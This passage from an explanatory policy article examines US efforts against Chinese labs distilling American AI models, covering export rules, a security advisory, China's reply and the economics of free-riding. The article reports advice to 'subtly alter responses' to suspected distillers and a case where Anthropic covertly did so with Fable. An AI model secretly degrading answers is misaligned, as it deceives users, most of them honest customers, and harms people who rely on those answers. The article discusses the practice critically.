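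| Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies | Sales to the Pentagon | None | Alibaba, for other reasons |
| November compute rule | American chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Little | Any of them that rent enough compute abroad |

The Pentagon added Alibaba to its 1260H list on 8 June, which news reports sometimes call a blacklisting. The list does not freeze assets and is separate from the Entity List, according to Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations*. Its main direct effect is on procurement. The Pentagon cannot contract with a listed company, and from 30 June 2027 it cannot buy goods or services that the company produces, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026).

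### The advice to alter answers

The joint advisory of 8 September bases its accusations against six Chinese companies partly on a faulty list of models. It also gives American developers voluntary advice. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest looking for accounts that use far more than their subscription would normally support, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and accounts with as much traffic as a large business. They also want model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare records, because a campaign spread over several services may look harmless on each.

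The agencies' most contentious recommendation is to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the campaigns are less useful. Anthropic did roughly this with Fable in June and apologised when users found out. The agencies would limit the practice to suspects, but Anthropic had done that too. In the earlier classifier example, more than nine in ten flagged accounts belonged to honest customers, who would get deliberately worse answers. If one of them relied on such an answer and lost money, the advisory would not protect the provider from a lawsuit.

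The method also seems unlikely to work. The agencies report that Chinese labs already check the quality of the answers they collect to detect countermeasures. In the published tests, altering the text did little to protect coding skills, which the labs seem to want most. The advice to compare records is more promising, but developers need clearer antitrust guidance before they will do much of it. Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that the Frontier Model Forum's members were sharing little about distillation for this reason.

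### Why chip controls do not reach a model's answers

American export rules apply to goods, software and technology that leave the country or are transferred abroad. When someone in Beijing sends a question to Claude, the chips that process it stay in the data centre and the customer receives only text. The Commerce Department's guidance used to treat even rented computing power as outside the rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the department's reason, which was that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Someone who buys answers gets even less than someone who rents a chip, because they cannot choose what the chip computes.

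The government can control some text, such as technical data on certain weapons. But distillers mostly want answers like solved maths problems or repaired programs, which are ordinary information. A Chinese lab that can't import an advanced chip can therefore pay per request for work done on one.

Congress or the Commerce Department could try to control access to the models, but a ban on Chinese customers would add little because the American companies already refuse them. Distillers get in by using false identities, so an effective rule would have to penalize providers that fail to check who their customers are. Honest customers, who greatly outnumber distillers, would also have to go through each extra check.

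The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to controlling models directly. It created an export category that covered only the weights of some advanced models, so selling answers would have remained legal. The government never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department formally removed the category in November 2026, in the same document that tightened control of overseas computing.

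### The November rule on overseas data centres

That document, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. The bureau runs the Commerce Department's export controls. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Being aware that this is highly probable counts as knowing. Anyone who already has the chips also needs a licence to start using them this way.

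The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of a chip's speed. An Nvidia H100 or H800 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which would be well over the threshold in a rented data centre abroad. The 512 H800s it used for 80 hours to train R1 would total about 8.1 million, which is under the threshold if the centre had no other Chinese customers. The 16 chips used in the s1 experiment would total about 2% of the threshold. Labs now use much more compute for reinforcement learning than DeepSeek did for R1, but the rule clearly restricts pretraining most, and a lab could still fine-tune a model on a rival's answers without coming near the threshold.

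The bureau closed some obvious ways around the rule. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also requires a licence when a centre's customer trains or supplies models for the restricted companies, so a lab can't simply have a foreign partner do the training. Operators that already serve such companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the bureau will decide applications case by case.

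Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or a subsidiary of one and the supplier meets certain reporting requirements. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays. It does not cover Chinese labs' use of chips already in China, or their purchases of answers from American models.

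The rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate rented computing. Congress has not clearly said whether it does, and the rule seems to assume that existing law is enough. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

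The Commerce Department, unusually, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes a split in the cabinet, in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favours selling American chips to China and Bessent is more hawkish. The split may help explain why Bessent's threat of Entity List designations had not been carried out, since the Commerce Department administers the list.

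### China's reply and the November summit

China gave its fullest official reply on 27 July. A Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said the American threats had no factual or legal grounds and were a typical form of "AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). In a note to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the translators at Georgetown University's CSET observe that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries.

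The two positions could both be true, but the flat denial is hard to maintain because Chinese researchers, including some at Alibaba, have published papers about training models on GPT's answers. The ministry has a stronger case on the law. As Reuters notes in Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), distillation is not illegal, although stealing API keys or paying with stolen cards is. American companies also distil Chinese models, as Thinking Machines did with Kimi, but Moonshot had published Kimi's weights, so that example doesn't rebut the complaint about false accounts.

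China has said it may take countermeasures. After the Pentagon updated its list in June, China imposed export controls and procurement restrictions on designated American companies. It could also restrict its own models. Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) reported in July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of the country's leading AI technology. That would hurt American companies that build on Chinese models, but it would also be awkward for a government that defends learning from other countries' models.

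The private talks in Chengdu in July went slightly better than the public exchanges. US Commerce Department officials raised the matter, and the Chinese side said it was open to acting against theft but, according to an American official, made no concrete commitments.

The two presidents had a chance to take this further at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, where they met for about an hour on 19 November, the day the compute rule took effect. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes an agreement to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that China's official account did not mention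 chip controls. None of these reports describes an agreement on distillation. The presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, so both governments have a reason to avoid a fight over sanctions until then.

### Free-riding and the incentive to invest

The economic case for government action is that nobody will pay for expensive research if rivals can buy the results cheaply. IAPS argues that distillation undermines the billions of dollars that American companies spend on research and development. A frontier developer pays for its failures as well as its successes, while a distiller pays mostly for the answers it keeps. If prices fall to what the distiller can afford to charge, the developer may not recover its costs.

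How much this matters depends on how many customers switch and how soon. In the earlier example, a copy that arrived after four months and took a fifth of sales cost the developer a tenth of its revenue over the life of the model. A loss of that size would make a project unprofitable only if its expected profit was below 10%. Some frontier models may well fall below that threshold, because developers spend so much on each one. But OpenAI committed to roughly tripling its spending on compute in 2026, a year after accusing DeepSeek, so the threat has not visibly discouraged it. It might have invested even more without distillation, but there is no good way to measure that.

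Governments usually protect inventors in exchange for something. A patent holder, for example, has to publish how the invention works and loses the monopoly after 20 years. A ban on distillation would protect a company that keeps its methods secret, with no obvious end date, and the public would get nothing in return except perhaps the next model sooner. Cheap copies also benefit customers, including American start-ups that could not afford frontier prices.

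The security argument is stronger in some ways, because it doesn't depend on anyone's profits. Just Security warns that abilities extracted from American models will reach the Chinese military. But the Chinese military could use a good Chinese model however its developer made it, so the argument depends on how much sooner distillation makes one available. IAPS cites a British government estimate that leading Chinese open-weight models trail the American frontier by about eight months, and says distillation probably helped. If distillation shortens that lag by a few months, stopping it would be useful to American forces but not decisive.

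### Whether the labs can complain

The most common objection to the labs' complaint is that they trained their own models on other people's writing, mostly without asking. The objection has force because the labs defend that training as fair use while asking the government to treat a rival's training on their models' outputs as theft.

Distillation differs from the labs' own collection of training data, but not all the differences favour the labs. A lab that collects public web pages usually hasn't agreed to a contract with their owners, whereas the distillers broke one. This distinction works well for ordinary web text but is much weaker for the pirated books in Anthropic's settlement. The labs could also argue that a distilled model competes directly with its teacher, while a language model does not replace a novel. But a chatbot that answers a question using a newspaper's reporting or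 a post on a programming forum can take readers away from the newspaper or the forum.

None of this gives the distillers a right to the answers. If Anthropic wronged authors, Moonshot did not compensate them by copying Claude. Both companies may now have some of those authors' work in their models without having paid for it.

The objection is more persuasive against the governments that would punish distillation. In the United States, authors have to argue case by case that a company infringed their copyright, and they may lose. Copyright probably doesn't protect a model's answers. If officials still treat copying those answers as intellectual-property theft, they will protect a model's output more strongly than the human work it was trained on. It would be more consistent to punish deception wherever it happens and otherwise let developers train on text they obtained lawfully. A lab that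 bought answers under its own name and broke the terms of service would face a contract claim, like any other customer.

### Drawing the line

Bessent's warning covers distillation that is covert, on an industrial scale and serious enough to be theft. He gave no threshold for any of the three, and good ones are hard to set. A limit on the number of requests would flag companies that run coding agents all day and researchers who test models on thousands of questions, but miss a lab that collects 1,000 well-chosen reasoning traces. A rule based on purpose would match the harm more closely, but it would be hard to enforce because the training happens on someone else's computers, and an engineer may use the same answer to fix a program and later to train a model.

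False identities, stolen keys and organised resale of accounts are the easiest to prove, because the provider has records of them. A rule against these would not affect honest research, and Beijing would find it difficult to oppose in principle. But it would not cover a lab that buys transcripts from a data vendor, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, or one that works through a reseller it can plausibly deny knowing about. The House bill partly deals with resellers by allowing officials to list the networks that provide fraudulent accounts as well as the labs that use them.

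Officials also need to show their evidence. The government bases Entity List additions on unpublished records, sometimes including classified intelligence. Secrecy makes sense for tracing a smuggler. But the advisory includes models released after the training they supposedly contributed to, and a similar mistake in an Entity List decision might cut a company off from its suppliers. Just Security thinks the annual public reports in the House bill would help, because they would have to explain each lab's methods and how much it relied on distillation.

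### Open models, researchers and allies

Sanctions on a lab that publishes its weights would also affect the people who use its models. Just Security warns that they would raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and would heavily burden cloud providers, which would have to screen customers and models for links to listed companies. An Entity List designation would probably not stop an American company from running a model it had already downloaded, but full sanctions might stop it from buying support or a commercial licence. American law exempts "informational materials" from IEEPA sanctions, and courts might have to decide whether a file of weights qualifies.

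Washington is also considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The rule would be much milder than a ban, and it would let customers know where their data goes and whose model they are using. But it might scare companies away from harmless models, especially if they expect sanctions to follow.

Neither measure would remove abilities that labs have already gained. Anyone can copy weights that a lab has published, and other Chinese labs can learn from those weights and the published methods without contacting an American company. Restrictions on individual companies do little to stop this second-hand spread.

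Much of the published work on distillation, including studies of defenses against it, uses Qwen models as students or relies on traces from R1. If American universities had to avoid Chinese weights and Beijing restricted foreign access to China's best models, outside researchers would also find it harder to study how distillation works or to check any government's claims about it.

Allied and neutral countries have a different complaint. The United States needs their help to shut down resellers and shell companies, which often operate outside both China and the United States. But the November rule puts new licence requirements on five countries that host or want data centres, and threatens those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter export controls and listings of their own companies. Because of an exception for American buyers, a US cloud company can bring chips to Malaysia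 more easily than a Malaysian company can. These governments might cooperate to keep their access to American chips, or they might buy more Chinese ones. Moonshot, meanwhile, has been trying to rent more computing power in Europe, so the rule's effectiveness will depend heavily on whether European data centres turn the company away.
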